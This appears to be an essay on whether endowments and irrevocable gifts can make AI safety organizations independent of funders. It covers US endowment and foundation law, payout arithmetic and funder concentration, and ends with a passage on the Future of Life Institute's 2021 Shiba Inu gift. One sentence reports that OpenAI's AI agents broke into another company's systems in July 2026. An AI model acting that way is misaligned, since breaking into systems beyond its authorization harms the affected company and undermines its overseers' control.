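# Endowments and Irrevocable Gifts as a Basis for Independent AI Safety Organizations

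## What endowments and irrevocable gifts are

An endowment is a fund that an organization invests so that the returns pay for its work over many years. Universities hold the best-known ones. In the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, a yearly survey by an association of college business officers and an investment manager, 657 American institutions reported a total of $944.3 billion. Nonprofits that work on AI safety, meaning research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, mostly rely on grants instead, and a funder who dislikes what a grantee publishes can decline to renew. One proposed remedy is permanent capital, which is money that an organization holds for long-term use and does not have to ask a funder to renew. It can be an endowment or a single very large gift that the donor cannot take back, such as the cryptocurrency that the Future of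 Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, received in 2021. Such money may make researchers independent of their funders, but it may also leave no outsider able to stop the people who run the organization. The extent of both effects depends partly on who holds the money and on what the donor put in writing.

A hypothetical safety organization, Northgate, spends $10 million a year. If it relies on yearly grants, it has to raise that amount again every year, and a funder that supplies $4 million of it has influence over Northgate's plans, even if no one intends this. A three-year grant of $30 million would let Northgate stop fundraising for about two years before it had to start again. An endowment could end the need to keep seeking grants, but it would have to be large. Endowed institutions often spend about 5 percent of their fund's value each year, known as the payout rate.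 At that rate, Northgate would need $200 million to cover its budget. At 4 percent it would need $250 million, roughly the size of the median endowment in the university survey.

Few institutions go that far. In Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026), an investment adviser's survey of 270 endowed nonprofits, the median private college drew 17.1 percent of its operating budget from its long-term investments, and the median cultural or environmental organization drew 20 percent. To cover 20 percent of its budget, Northgate would need a $40 million fund supplying $2 million a year, and it would still have to raise the other $8 million each year.

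### Irrevocable, unrestricted and permanent

According to Dryburgh's *The Law of Endowments* (2017), donors usually use "endowment" to mean a sum of which the charity spends only the income. The legal meaning is narrower: a fund that the charity may not spend all at once because the written terms of the gift forbid it. This definition comes from the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA), a model statute drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (2006) and enacted by nearly every US state. Under UPMIFA, the limit on spending must come from a "gift instrument", meaning a written record of the terms rather than a conversation. This can be a will, a contract, an email, or sometimes the charity's own fundraising letter.

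When a donor has legally fixed the principal or the purpose in this way, the result is a donor-restricted endowment. A board can also treat money that came without conditions as an endowment, called a quasi-endowment, and can later reverse that decision. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024), the US tax agency's guide to a schedule that many charities attach to their annual return, define a quasi-endowment partly by the board's right to spend it at any time. UPMIFA's spending limits do not apply to such money. Both kinds of fund are called endowments, but charities that file the schedule must report what percentage of the total is quasi-endowment, so outsiders can check.

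A charity may use a restricted gift only for the purpose or period the donor set. It may use an unrestricted gift for anything within its mission. A letter from the donor saying that the money is for one kind of project is enough to restrict a gift, even if the charity's own articles would permit much else. An irrevocable gift is a completed gift that the donor has no right to take back. An ordinary donation is irrevocable too, even $20 given online, so a $200 million gift is unusual because of how much the donor gives up at once.

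People often treat "irrevocable", "unrestricted" and "permanent" as the same thing, but a gift can have one of these properties without the others. If a donor wires Northgate $3 million for a two-year study of deception in language models, the gift is irrevocable but neither unrestricted nor permanent, because Northgate can spend it only on that study and will have spent it all in two years. If the donor wires $200 million for general purposes, the gift is irrevocable and unrestricted but not permanent. The board could put it in a quasi-endowment in January and spend it all on computing in March. A gift of $200 million to endow work on one research technique forever is irrevocable and permanent but restricted, so Northgate would be badly placed if the technique turned out not to matter, though a court can sometimes loosen such terms.

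A permanent fund may not be fully irrevocable, because a donor can write terms that return the fund to the donor if the charity closes or the fund's purpose fails. A funder who promises $10 million a year for general support but keeps the right to stop is offering unrestricted money that is not permanent, and each payment becomes irrevocable only when it is made. If a donor requires the principal to be kept forever but lets the income be spent on anything, accountants still classify the fund as "restricted" because of the principal.

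### Who can hold the money

Northgate is an operating charity, meaning it does the work itself, and it can keep the fund on its own books. Its board then decides what to spend without another body's approval, subject to the donor's terms and, if the donor created an endowment, to UPMIFA.

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Its directors, often people the donor chose, control its spending, but federal tax law sets a minimum. Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations* explains that this is generally 5 percent a year of the market value of the assets that the foundation does not use directly in its charitable work, less any debt it took on to buy them. On $200 million with no debt, the minimum is $10 million. Grants and reasonable administrative costs count towards it, but according to the IRS, payments to an organization that the foundation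 controls generally do not. A foundation has until the end of the following year to make up a shortfall before it owes a 30 percent tax on what it failed to distribute. The rule allows it to spend more than 5 percent, or everything.

Northgate could be either the grantee or the private foundation in this arrangement. If a foundation holds the $200 million and makes grants, Northgate is asking for money again, though from a funder with permanent capital. But Northgate could itself be a private foundation, because a US charity is one by default unless it qualifies for another status. Charities usually qualify by showing broad public support, which an organization living on one donor's gift may fail to do. Tax law calls foundations that run their own programs operating foundations. The 30 percent tax does not apply to them, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary of the statute, but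 they have their own spending tests.

A supporting organization is a charity that exists to support another named charity, often by holding its investments. Its big donors may not run it. Under the rules in the IRS's *Supporting organizations*, "disqualified persons", a category that takes in large donors and their families, may not control one, and control includes the practical power to block an important act as well as to order it. How much say Northgate would have depends on the type of organization:

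- In a Type I organization, Northgate would typically appoint most of the directors, much as a parent company does with a subsidiary.
- In a Type II organization, the same people would typically form a majority on both boards.
- In a Type III organization, Northgate might appoint a single director, so long as it kept a significant voice in how the organization managed and used the assets.

Type III organizations face extra conditions because their tie to the charity they support is looser. If such an organization mostly invests and makes grants, it must pay out each year the greater of 85 percent of its adjusted net income or 3.5 percent of the value of its assets. At least a third of that required amount has to go to charities that have good reason to monitor it, for instance because it supplies 10 percent or more of their support. For Northgate that would mean about $1 million a year. A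 donor who wants a second board between the researchers and the principal would consider a Type III organization first. However, a Type I or Type III organization may not accept gifts from someone who controls the board of the charity it supports.

The last option is a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. Once the donor has contributed, they no longer own the money. According to the IRS, the charity that runs the account (the "sponsoring organization") has legal control, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising on grants and investments. IRS testimony on abuses of these accounts held that the sponsor must have the right to disregard that advice. This arrangement is the weakest of the four for Northgate. Even if a donor has irrevocably contributed $200 million and taken the tax deduction, Northgate has no claim to the money. An account reserved for Northgate would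 not qualify as a donor-advised fund, because the IRS definition excludes any account that makes distributions only to a single identified organization.

### How much a charity may spend

When a donor has created an endowment, UPMIFA lets the charity spend as much as it judges prudent for the fund's uses, purposes and intended duration. The people deciding must act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. They must also weigh seven factors, where relevant: the duration and preservation of the fund, the purposes of the charity and of the fund, general economic conditions, inflation or deflation, the expected total return, the charity's other resources, and its investment policy. The NCCUSL drafters' comments on the statute put the fund's endurance ahead of the charity's wider needs. Many people in AI safety think the next few years will be decisive. If Northgate's board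 agreed, it could vote to spend all of a quasi-endowment, but it would have a hard time defending the same vote for a perpetual endowment.

The 1972 statute that UPMIFA replaced barred a charity from spending below a fund's "historic dollar value", the sum of the gifts as valued when donors made them. If an endowment built from $200 million in gifts fell to $190 million, the charity could find itself paying out little or nothing for several years, and charities received conflicting legal advice about what they could still do. UPMIFA dropped that limit, so a charity may now keep spending from such a fund if it is prudent to do so. If a donor writes only that Northgate may spend "the income", UPMIFA treats the gift as a lasting fund with a sensible yearly payout that can include capital gains. A donor who wants Northgate to spend only dividends and interest has to say so specifically. Donors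 can also set a range, such as 3 to 5 percent a year, and a charity that accepts the gift has to keep to it.

States could add an optional clause to the standard that creates a presumption of imprudence when a charity spends more than 7 percent of a fund's value in a year. The value is averaged over at least three years, and the charity can rebut the presumption. If Northgate's fund had averaged $200 million, the presumption would apply to spending above $14 million. Spending less than the threshold does not prove that the spending was prudent. Utah has the clause, in the Utah Code's *Rebuttable presumption of imprudence*, but the committee that drafted the Kansas version left it out.

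The standard also covers endowments with an end date. If a donor directs Northgate to use up a fund over twenty years, prudence means spreading the spending over those years, at a much higher rate than a perpetual fund could sustain. With returns of 5 percent a year after inflation, a $200 million fund could pay out about $16 million a year for twenty years, or $10 million a year forever.

Most charities turn all this into a spending formula. In a Cambridge Associates survey, which excluded foundations because the law partly sets their spending, 75 percent of institutions spent a percentage of their fund's market value. Of those, 45 percent aimed for exactly 5 percent, and nearly all the rest aimed for between 4 and 5 percent. About half applied the percentage to the fund's average value over the last twelve quarters, so that one bad year would not sharply reduce the budget. Hardly any used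 the value on a single day.

Averaging makes payouts fall more gradually in a slump. Suppose Northgate's fund has stood at $200 million for three years, paying out 5 percent, or $10 million, a year, and then drops by 30 percent to $140 million and stays there. Without averaging, next year's payout is $7 million. If the payout is based on a twelve-quarter average, that average is still $180 million a year after the drop, and the payout is $9 million. It falls to $8 million in the second year and $7 million in the third. This gives Northgate time to find other money or shrink in an orderly way, but the extra payouts come out of principal, and the $9 million is 6.4 percent of the fund's value at that point. In a boom, the average lags behind the fund's rising value, so the charity spends less than 5 percent of its current wealth.

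Some institutions smooth their spending further. Under a constant growth rule, which 7 percent used, the charity raises last year's spending by inflation or a set percentage whatever the market does, usually within a cap and a floor. A hybrid rule, which 15 percent used, combines constant growth with a percentage of market value, most often with 70 percent of the weight on constant growth. In the slump above, with inflation at 3 percent, that blend would give Northgate about $9.9 million in the first year, so the crash would barely affect its spending until later. Institutions that depend most on their investments tend to choose these rules. The median hybrid user drew 29 percent of its budget from its portfolio, against 10.8 percent for those using only a percentage of market value. A fully endowed Northgate would have the same reason to want steady payouts, but more to lose if keeping them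 steady depleted the fund.

For a fund to last, its returns have to cover the payout, inflation and costs. Universities conventionally aim to earn inflation plus 5 percent. Those that NACUBO and Commonfund surveyed spent 4.9 percent of their endowments in fiscal 2025, and their returns averaged 7.7 percent a year over ten years and 6.6 percent over twenty-five. A fund that earned 6.6 percent and spent 4.9 percent throughout those twenty-five years, with no new gifts, would have grown by about 1.7 percent a year. That is less than US inflation over the period, so the fund would slowly have lost purchasing power.

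English law is closer to the donor's everyday idea of an endowment. *Total return investment for permanently endowed charities*, guidance from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, explains that the standard rules let a charity spend interest, rent and dividends but require it to reinvest any gains, unless the trustees formally resolve to adopt a total return approach. To spend the principal of a fund worth more than £25,000, the trustees must resolve that spending it would serve the fund's purposes better than keeping it, and then get the Commission's authority, according to the Commission's *Permanent endowment*. If Northgate were a London charity and needed money quickly, it might do better to borrow from its own endowment, since trustees can generally borrow up to 25 percent of a fund's value without the Commission's authority if they repay it within twenty years.

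## The argument that permanent capital frees research

The case for endowing a safety organization consists of four claims:

1. A funder who can stop paying influences what an organization studies and what it says in public.
2. Income that nobody can stop removes that influence.
3. The fund is large enough for the organization to live on.
4. No pressure that distorts the work as badly takes the funder's place.

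The argument depends on all four conditions. If Northgate owned a $5 million fund outright, no donor could touch it, but it would pay only about $225,000 a year, and the funder who supplies $4 million would have as much influence as before. If Northgate instead held $250 million entirely in one AI company's shares, it might never need another grant but still hesitate to publish bad news about that company.

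Once Northgate owns an unrestricted fund, the donor has no formal say over it, though Northgate may still want to please the donor if it hopes for another gift. Governments keep some power over any endowment. Tait (2025), in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, describes proposals to raise the tax on some American universities' endowments from 1.4 percent to 21 percent.

Opponents of endowments can accept most of this and still object that an endowment removes useful outside scrutiny along with funders' meddling. A safety nonprofit has no customers who stop buying when its work is poor, and it may take years to learn whether its research on future AI systems is useful. When a grant runs out, an outside funder has to review what the money produced and decide whether to pay for more. Northgate's board could do that job, but board members often choose their own successors and may be friends of the director.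 If a team spends three years on an idea that is going nowhere, the funder may be the only outsider with both a reason to notice and the power to act.

Both sides therefore agree that renewal gives funders power but disagree about how funders use it. The opponents are right only if renewal decisions at least roughly follow the quality of the research.

### What funders do with the power to stop

According to resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), organizations yield to whoever controls the resources they need. They yield more when the resource is vital, when the supplier has discretion over who gets it, and when there are few other suppliers. A nonprofit that depends on one large foundation's grants meets all three conditions, but the theory does not specify how much the foundation influences its research.

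The best measurements of how research results vary with funding come from medicine, where clinical trials are numerous and alike enough to compare. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Manufacturer-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favorable results for the product and 1.34 times as likely to draw favorable conclusions, according to the review's figures as cited in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021). So if 50 in 100 independent trials reported favorable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Standard checks for weak methods did not explain the gap.

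That effect is large, but it is a poor test of whether the fear of losing a grant distorts research. Sismondo points out that drug companies usually design, run, analyze and write up the trials themselves, and that 70 to 75 percent of their trial spending goes to contract research firms instead of independent researchers. Funding from other sources seems to weaken the effect. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding, although companies may also be selective about which trials they fund jointly. A foundation that pays for AI safety research has no drug to sell, so I would expect it to influence which papers people write more than what those papers conclude.

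The clearest case in the field began in June 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and would not expand into new causes by default. Good Ventures was the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The cuts came to less than 5 percent of the foundation's yearly grants. The foundation explained that so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff, who had evaluated the research, did not make the decision.

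In *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologized to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He said his staff had wanted to explore a new area, whether digital minds could matter morally, that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. In the comments, Moskovitz explained that every cause used up some of his limited energy, which was harder to spare where he lacked conviction. Based on what one grantee had told him about Open Philanthropy's staff, he also accepted that his decisions had had an unintended chilling effect. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy, case by case.

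Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. He wrote in a fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, although as far as he knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong very much worth funding. Lightcone had shrunk from about $8 million a year to $3 million, and had about $200,000 in the bank.

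The announcement did not cause the whole fall. Most of it came in 2023, when Lightcone was also dealing with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had been another large funder. Lightcone eventually returned about half of what that foundation had given it. Open Philanthropy had also already begun to withdraw its support. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for some of Lightcone's work outside LessWrong.

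People disagree about the motive. Habryka claims in the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation, so a project had to be obviously low-risk as well as good. The hosts call the episode pretty one-sided. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a thread on an effective altruism forum, a commenter cited Open Philanthropy's past grants to the Niskanen Center and the American Conservative Union in response to the related charge that it avoided anything right-leaning. But limited energy and worry about reputation are both reasons for stopping that have little to do with the quality of the research.

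Other grantees in the thread describe getting replacement funding from another foundation, the Navigation Fund. The Shrimp Welfare Project had been getting 80 to 90 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy, and the Navigation Fund agreed to fill the gap at least through the end of 2026. It also took on the insect welfare work of Rethink Priorities, a research group, through 2026, but the group's other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

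### How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving still provides most AI safety funding. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's main funders, puts its 2025 grants at $400 million, nearly three-quarters of the total. The other funders listed gave roughly $150 million combined. For 2026, the digest projects a total of about $1.8 billion, with $1 billion, or about 56 percent, from Coefficient. Its share is falling because other funders are growing faster, chiefly Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

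These are best guesses, with some double counting between funders, and the $1 billion looks high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Berger expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and about half of that is going to global health charities. If the $1 billion were right, almost nothing would be left for farm animals and everything else Coefficient funds. The $36 million grant went to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

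Funding concentration matters because it affects whether a grantee can replace a funder who leaves. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that for many organizations no other funder could step in as the majority funder. He recalls strategy meetings at which people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and declares the conflict of interest. Even so, a comparison of published results would miss this kind of influence, because the organization drops the idea before anyone writes it up.

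### How good a check renewal is

Funders may have little time to review each application. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or under nine minutes each. The evaluator who wrote the account had often spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Evaluators also have to allow for exaggeration, because grantees have a reason to oversell themselves.

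Coefficient can examine grants more closely. The funder digest estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 70 full-time staff working on AI safety, for 226 public grants in 2025. Lewars, who wants more large funders, concedes that Coefficient and the charity evaluator GiveWell probably have more expertise than any newcomer would.

He also warns that when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs only one willing funder, even if all the others would refuse. An endowed organization could go ahead without any. If Northgate wanted to publish a method that most experts thought would help someone misuse AI, a funder might stop it by threatening to leave, but that threat would not work if Northgate had an endowment. Renewal can therefore be worth having to prevent the worst decisions, even if funders are poor judges of ordinary research.

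### How much capital it takes

An organization needs capital equal to its annual budget divided by the payout rate. At 4.5 percent, Northgate needs about $222 million, which is about 40 percent of what all the funders in the digest gave to AI safety in 2025.

The formula assumes that costs rise only as fast as prices. Suppose the fund earns a return *r* after inflation and fees, and the budget *B* grows by *g* a year on top of inflation, with the first payment a year from now. The fund has to equal the present value of all the payments:

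*B*/(1 + *r*) + *B*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *B*/(*r* − *g*)

With a return of 4.5 percent and costs that rise only with inflation, this gives the same $222 million. If salaries and computing make Northgate's costs grow one percentage point a year faster than inflation, it needs $286 million. At two points, it needs $400 million.

Few donors will give that much to one organization, so a partial endowment is the likelier outcome. For a $10 million budget, in millions of dollars:

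| Share of budget covered | 4% payout | 4.5% payout | 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75 | 67 | 60 |
| 80% | 200 | 178 | 160 |
| 100% | 250 | 222 | 200 |

Suppose Northgate has $10 million a year in grants and then receives a $67 million fund that pays $3 million a year. If it keeps its budget at $10 million, it needs only $7 million from funders who have been giving $10 million. It can lose any one funder who gives up to $3 million without cutting jobs. If the $4 million funder leaves, it is $1 million short, which it could probably raise. If all of them leave, it can pay for less than a third of its work. An organization like the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gets 80 percent or more of its money from one source, would need the fund in the middle row of the table to be able to refuse that source.

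Northgate loses this freedom if it spends the new money on growth. If it hires more people and its budget rises to $13 million, losing the $4 million funder would leave the same shortfall as before the gift.

If the board is free to spend the principal, the $67 million fund could pay Northgate's entire budget for about eight years without grants, assuming a return of 4.5 percent after inflation. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, made a similar calculation for Yale, whose endowment was then 4.4 times its annual budget. Federal money covered about a quarter of that budget. The endowment could have replaced all the federal money for twenty years, or for about eight years if Yale could spend only the unrestricted part.

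Yale had been reluctant to use its endowment as a financial buffer. During the 1970s its budget stayed flat after inflation while energy and other costs rose. But from 1971 to 1980 its spending from the endowment, less new gifts, averaged only 2.21 percent a year, well under the 4.5 percent it estimated as its long-run return. Hansmann acknowledges that the stock market was falling and that it was a bad time to sell. He also notes that rules for spending a fixed percentage pass shocks to the endowment on to the budget, which a buffer should protect. A safety organization with a similar rule would have to be willing to break it when a funder left.

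### Hansmann's doubts about endowments

Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, asked why universities save so much money instead of spending it on research and teaching. The usual answer was that fairness between generations requires trustees to preserve the fund, so that future students benefit as much as present ones. He called this "a singularly weak justification". Future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them moves money from poorer people to richer ones. Research and teaching are also investments in the future, so buying stocks instead makes sense only if they bring a better return. That objection is even harder to answer for a safety organization that expects the next few years to decide how AI turns out.

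He finds other explanations incomplete. It is sensible for a university to spread one huge gift over several years, but that does not require keeping the money forever. Tax exemption encourages saving, but Harvard and Yale had built substantial endowments before the United States had a permanent income tax. Some donors give to endowments because they want to be remembered long after they die.

Hansmann takes reputation more seriously. A degree loses some of its value if the university declines or closes, so students have a reason to prefer a university that looks certain to last, and a large endowment gives them that assurance. Similarly, a government that relies on an organization's tests of AI systems would like the organization to still be there to defend them. But Hansmann doubts that reputation justifies very large reserves, since he could find few prominent private universities that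 had failed for lack of money.

Protection from outside demands is the explanation closest to the argument for endowing safety research. Hansmann writes that an endowment can be a reserve that covers a shortfall after the university says something unpopular, or its regular income can replace money from funders who pressure the university. Harvard got 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature between 1700 and 1800, and Yale also relied on public money. Both faced pressure over what they taught, especially about religion, and sometimes lost funds when they resisted. After the public money ended in the early nineteenth century, they raised endowments from private donors, and by the 1840s these supplied more than 40 percent of their income.

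The legislatures lost most of their influence to donors, and Boston's business elite came to dominate Harvard's administration. This is the best historical evidence against the claim that no equally distorting pressure replaces the funder's, and it is a reason to look closely at who gives the capital and whether they or their friends then join the board.

Hansmann also doubts that universities kept building endowments for the sake of independence. If they had, they would have saved more as they came to depend on federal money after the Second World War. Instead, Yale's annual budget grew from 8 percent of its endowment in 1946 to 33 percent in 1976, partly because the stock market did badly in the 1970s. He is undecided about whether independence is desirable. It may protect the pursuit of knowledge from shifts in ideology, or, as Adam Smith argued about endowed colleges, it may allow "irrelevance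 and sloth".

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum makes a more confident argument in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008). He argues that stable institutions which make decisions on academic values, without answering to markets or elections, are a very great social good. His argument depends on those values having some force inside the institution. In a university, professors in other departments, outside reviewers and rival scholars can all object to bad work, whoever pays for it. A safety nonprofit with twenty staff has fewer people who can object, and most of them work for the director.

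## The Future of Life Institute's 2021 cryptocurrency gift

The Future of Life Institute had far fewer than twenty staff when it became one of the richest organizations in AI safety. In 2020 it raised $482,000, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and ended the year with $2.4 million. In 2021 it reported contributions of $670.5 million, nearly 1,400 times as much as it raised the year before. Almost all of that came from one donor, who later objected publicly to the Institute's change of direction, which makes the case a rare test of what a donor can still do after giving the money away.

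### A gift nobody planned

In August 2020 a developer using the alias Ryoshi created Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency, and gave half of all the coins, unsolicited, to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) quotes Ryoshi's reasoning that the currency would survive as long as Buterin did not sell. The creators also wanted to advertise that Buterin owned half the supply, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* (2026), a repost of an article by the news site CoinDesk.

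By May 2021 the coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin described what he did next in a post on X on March 13, 2026. He wanted to sell before the bubble burst, but to access the tokens he had to add two 78-digit numbers. One was on a piece of paper in his backpack, and the other was in a closet in Canada, so his stepmother read it to him over the phone. He sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He split the rest between CryptoRelief, a fund for COVID relief in India, and the Future of Life Institute.

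The "rest" was a small part of what Ryoshi had sent Buterin. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026), a disclosure report on the currency, puts the number of coins he "burned" (permanently destroyed) at more than 410 trillion, about eight times the 50 trillion he gave to the Indian fund.

It was unclear how much the donated tokens would sell for. When Buterin announced the Indian gift on May 12, 2021, the price of SHIB fell by 33 percent, and the head of one cryptocurrency exchange told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens. Buterin expected the Institute to get between $10 million and $25 million, but it got about $500 million. He recalled that CryptoRelief did similarly well with its half.

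The donor thought his gift would pay for a few years of work, but it could pay for decades. A donor who knew he was giving over half a billion dollars might have paid it in installments, specified its purpose in writing, or asked for a seat on the board. The Institute's freedom is partly a result of his underestimating demand for the coin, which limits what can be concluded from the case.

Buterin had some idea of the Institute's plans. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his recollection of a "comprehensive roadmap" that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and to help people find out the truth in hostile conditions. But he did not make the roadmap a condition of the gift. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes the gift as "unconditional", and the Institute's 2021 tax return classed all its net assets as free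 of donor restrictions.

### What the tokens were worth in the end

Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* lists $670.5 million in contributions on the 2021 return, of which $665.9 million was non-cash. A charity generally records donated property at its value on the day it arrives, and if the price falls before the charity sells, it records the difference as a loss. The Institute lost $123.6 million on sales that year, about 19 percent of the recorded value of its non-cash gifts. Subtracting that loss from the non-cash gifts leaves $542 million, roughly in line with Buterin's figure.

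At the end of 2021 the Institute had net assets of $537.1 million. It held $78 million in cash and short-term savings, $335 million in securities that were not publicly traded, and $124 million in "other assets", a catch-all category that may have included tokens it had not yet sold. It had four employees and spent $16.1 million during the year. Of that, $13.4 million went to grants, including $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for truth-finding tools.

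The Future of Life Institute had further losses in 2022. Its tax return lists $90.0 million in losses on sales, while its *Statements of Financial Position* give a total of $150.8 million, which includes declines in the value of assets it still held. Shares, bonds and cryptocurrencies all fell that year, so the tokens may not account for the whole loss. Losses over the two years came to about $274 million, or 41 percent of the value of the non-cash gifts when the Institute received them. That left roughly $390 million, at least fifteen times what Buterin had expected.

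The later figures in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Grants made | Total spending | Investment gain or loss | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.4 | 16.1 | −123.6 (sales only) | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 379.0 | −150.8 | 11.6 |
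| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 0.0 | 4.3 |

The Institute gave away most of the remaining money, much of it to charities run by its own directors. The last column alone could give the impression that the Institute had used up half a billion dollars in a year.

### Where the grants went

The largest grant listed in Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an online profile of the Institute for grant seekers, is $162,587,667 "to establish the Lightcone Foundation", a charity unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Another $25,025,000 set up the Future of Life Foundation, a second new affiliate. Kindora wrongly dates both grants to 2025. The Lightcone Foundation reported receiving the first sum in 2022, and Cause IQ, another directory of nonprofits, shows the Future of Life Foundation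 receiving the second that year.

The other grants on the list are much smaller. They include $1.5 million for an association that promotes safe and ethical AI, $1.1 million for a platform that supports biodiversity conservation, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI and global risk, and $620,000 for university research into the consequences of nuclear war. Kindora's list mixes undated grants from 2022 to 2024 and totals $207 million. Subtracting the Institute's 2023 and 2024 grants leaves about $190 million for 2022, so the list omits roughly $180 million of that year's $372.7 million. The affiliates could therefore hold more of the gift than the two founding grants suggest.

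The Lightcone Foundation had no employees in 2022, according to its first tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces. It received the $162.6 million, mostly as publicly traded securities, and ended the year with $147.7 million invested in securities, hedge funds and private company stakes. Its one grant was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to open a donor-advised fund. It told the IRS that it closely advises on and monitors payments from that fund, though the community foundation has the final say over them.

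On paper, the Lightcone Foundation exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, not the Institute. It is a Type II supporting organization, so the same people would normally control both foundations. It reported on the form that it had also supported others, and explained that its grantmaking served the Future of Life Foundation's mission, which is the same as its own.

The Lightcone Foundation also reported on its return that it held no endowment, either restricted by a donor or set up by a board. It classed all $147.7 million as money with donor restrictions. The donor was the Institute, so the restriction, whatever it requires, came from the Institute and not from Buterin.

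### A charity with one funder

The money has been returning to the Institute in growing amounts. Kindora's profile of the Lightcone Foundation lists grants to the Institute of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. It dates them to 2026, but they match to the dollar the donated investments that the Institute recorded in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave the Institute $45.2 million, and the auditors noted that a single donor had supplied 99 percent of the Institute's revenue.

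By the measures in the previous section, the Institute depends more on one funder than almost any grantee of Coefficient Giving does. Its $4.3 million in net assets would cover about a month of spending at the 2025 rate. Its position is still comfortable because the funder is an affiliate. The Institute explains on its website that "our funds functioning as an endowment", an accounting term for a quasi-endowment, covered the gap between its income and its spending in 2025. But its own accounts for that year show no such fund, only a contribution of $45.2 million, so the phrase must refer to money in an affiliate.

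The Lightcone Foundation was not spending much like an endowment in 2025 either. Kindora's profile lists $174.4 million, probably its total assets at the end of 2024. If so, its investments had done well, since it had given away about $46 million over the previous two years and still had more than it started with. The usual 5 percent payout on $174.4 million would be $8.7 million. The grant to the Institute alone was five times that, or 26 percent of the fund. Without growth or new gifts, the foundation could make a grant of that size each year for less than four years.

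To spend $46.2 million a year forever at a 5 percent payout, the Institute and its affiliates would need about $924 million. But more than half of the 2025 spending was grants to other charities, which the Institute could cut without dismissing anyone. Its own programs and management cost $19.5 million, which a fund of $390 million could cover indefinitely, and the Buterin gift was worth about that much after the losses. The directors may well have decided that money spent on AI risk now is worth more than money spent in 2050, and because the gift is unrestricted, they are free to make that choice. The gift could have been a permanent endowment, but they are not using it as one.

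Tax status is a likely reason for keeping the money in a separate organization from the one that spends it, since a supporting organization is not a private foundation even if all its money came from one donor. According to its 2025 audit, the Future of Life Institute itself is now not classed as a private foundation, under the section of the tax code that covers supporting organizations. Keeping investments in a separate charity can also protect them if someone sues the charity that does the public work. Both reasons are ordinary, and neither requires the same people to run all the charities.

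### The same people on several boards

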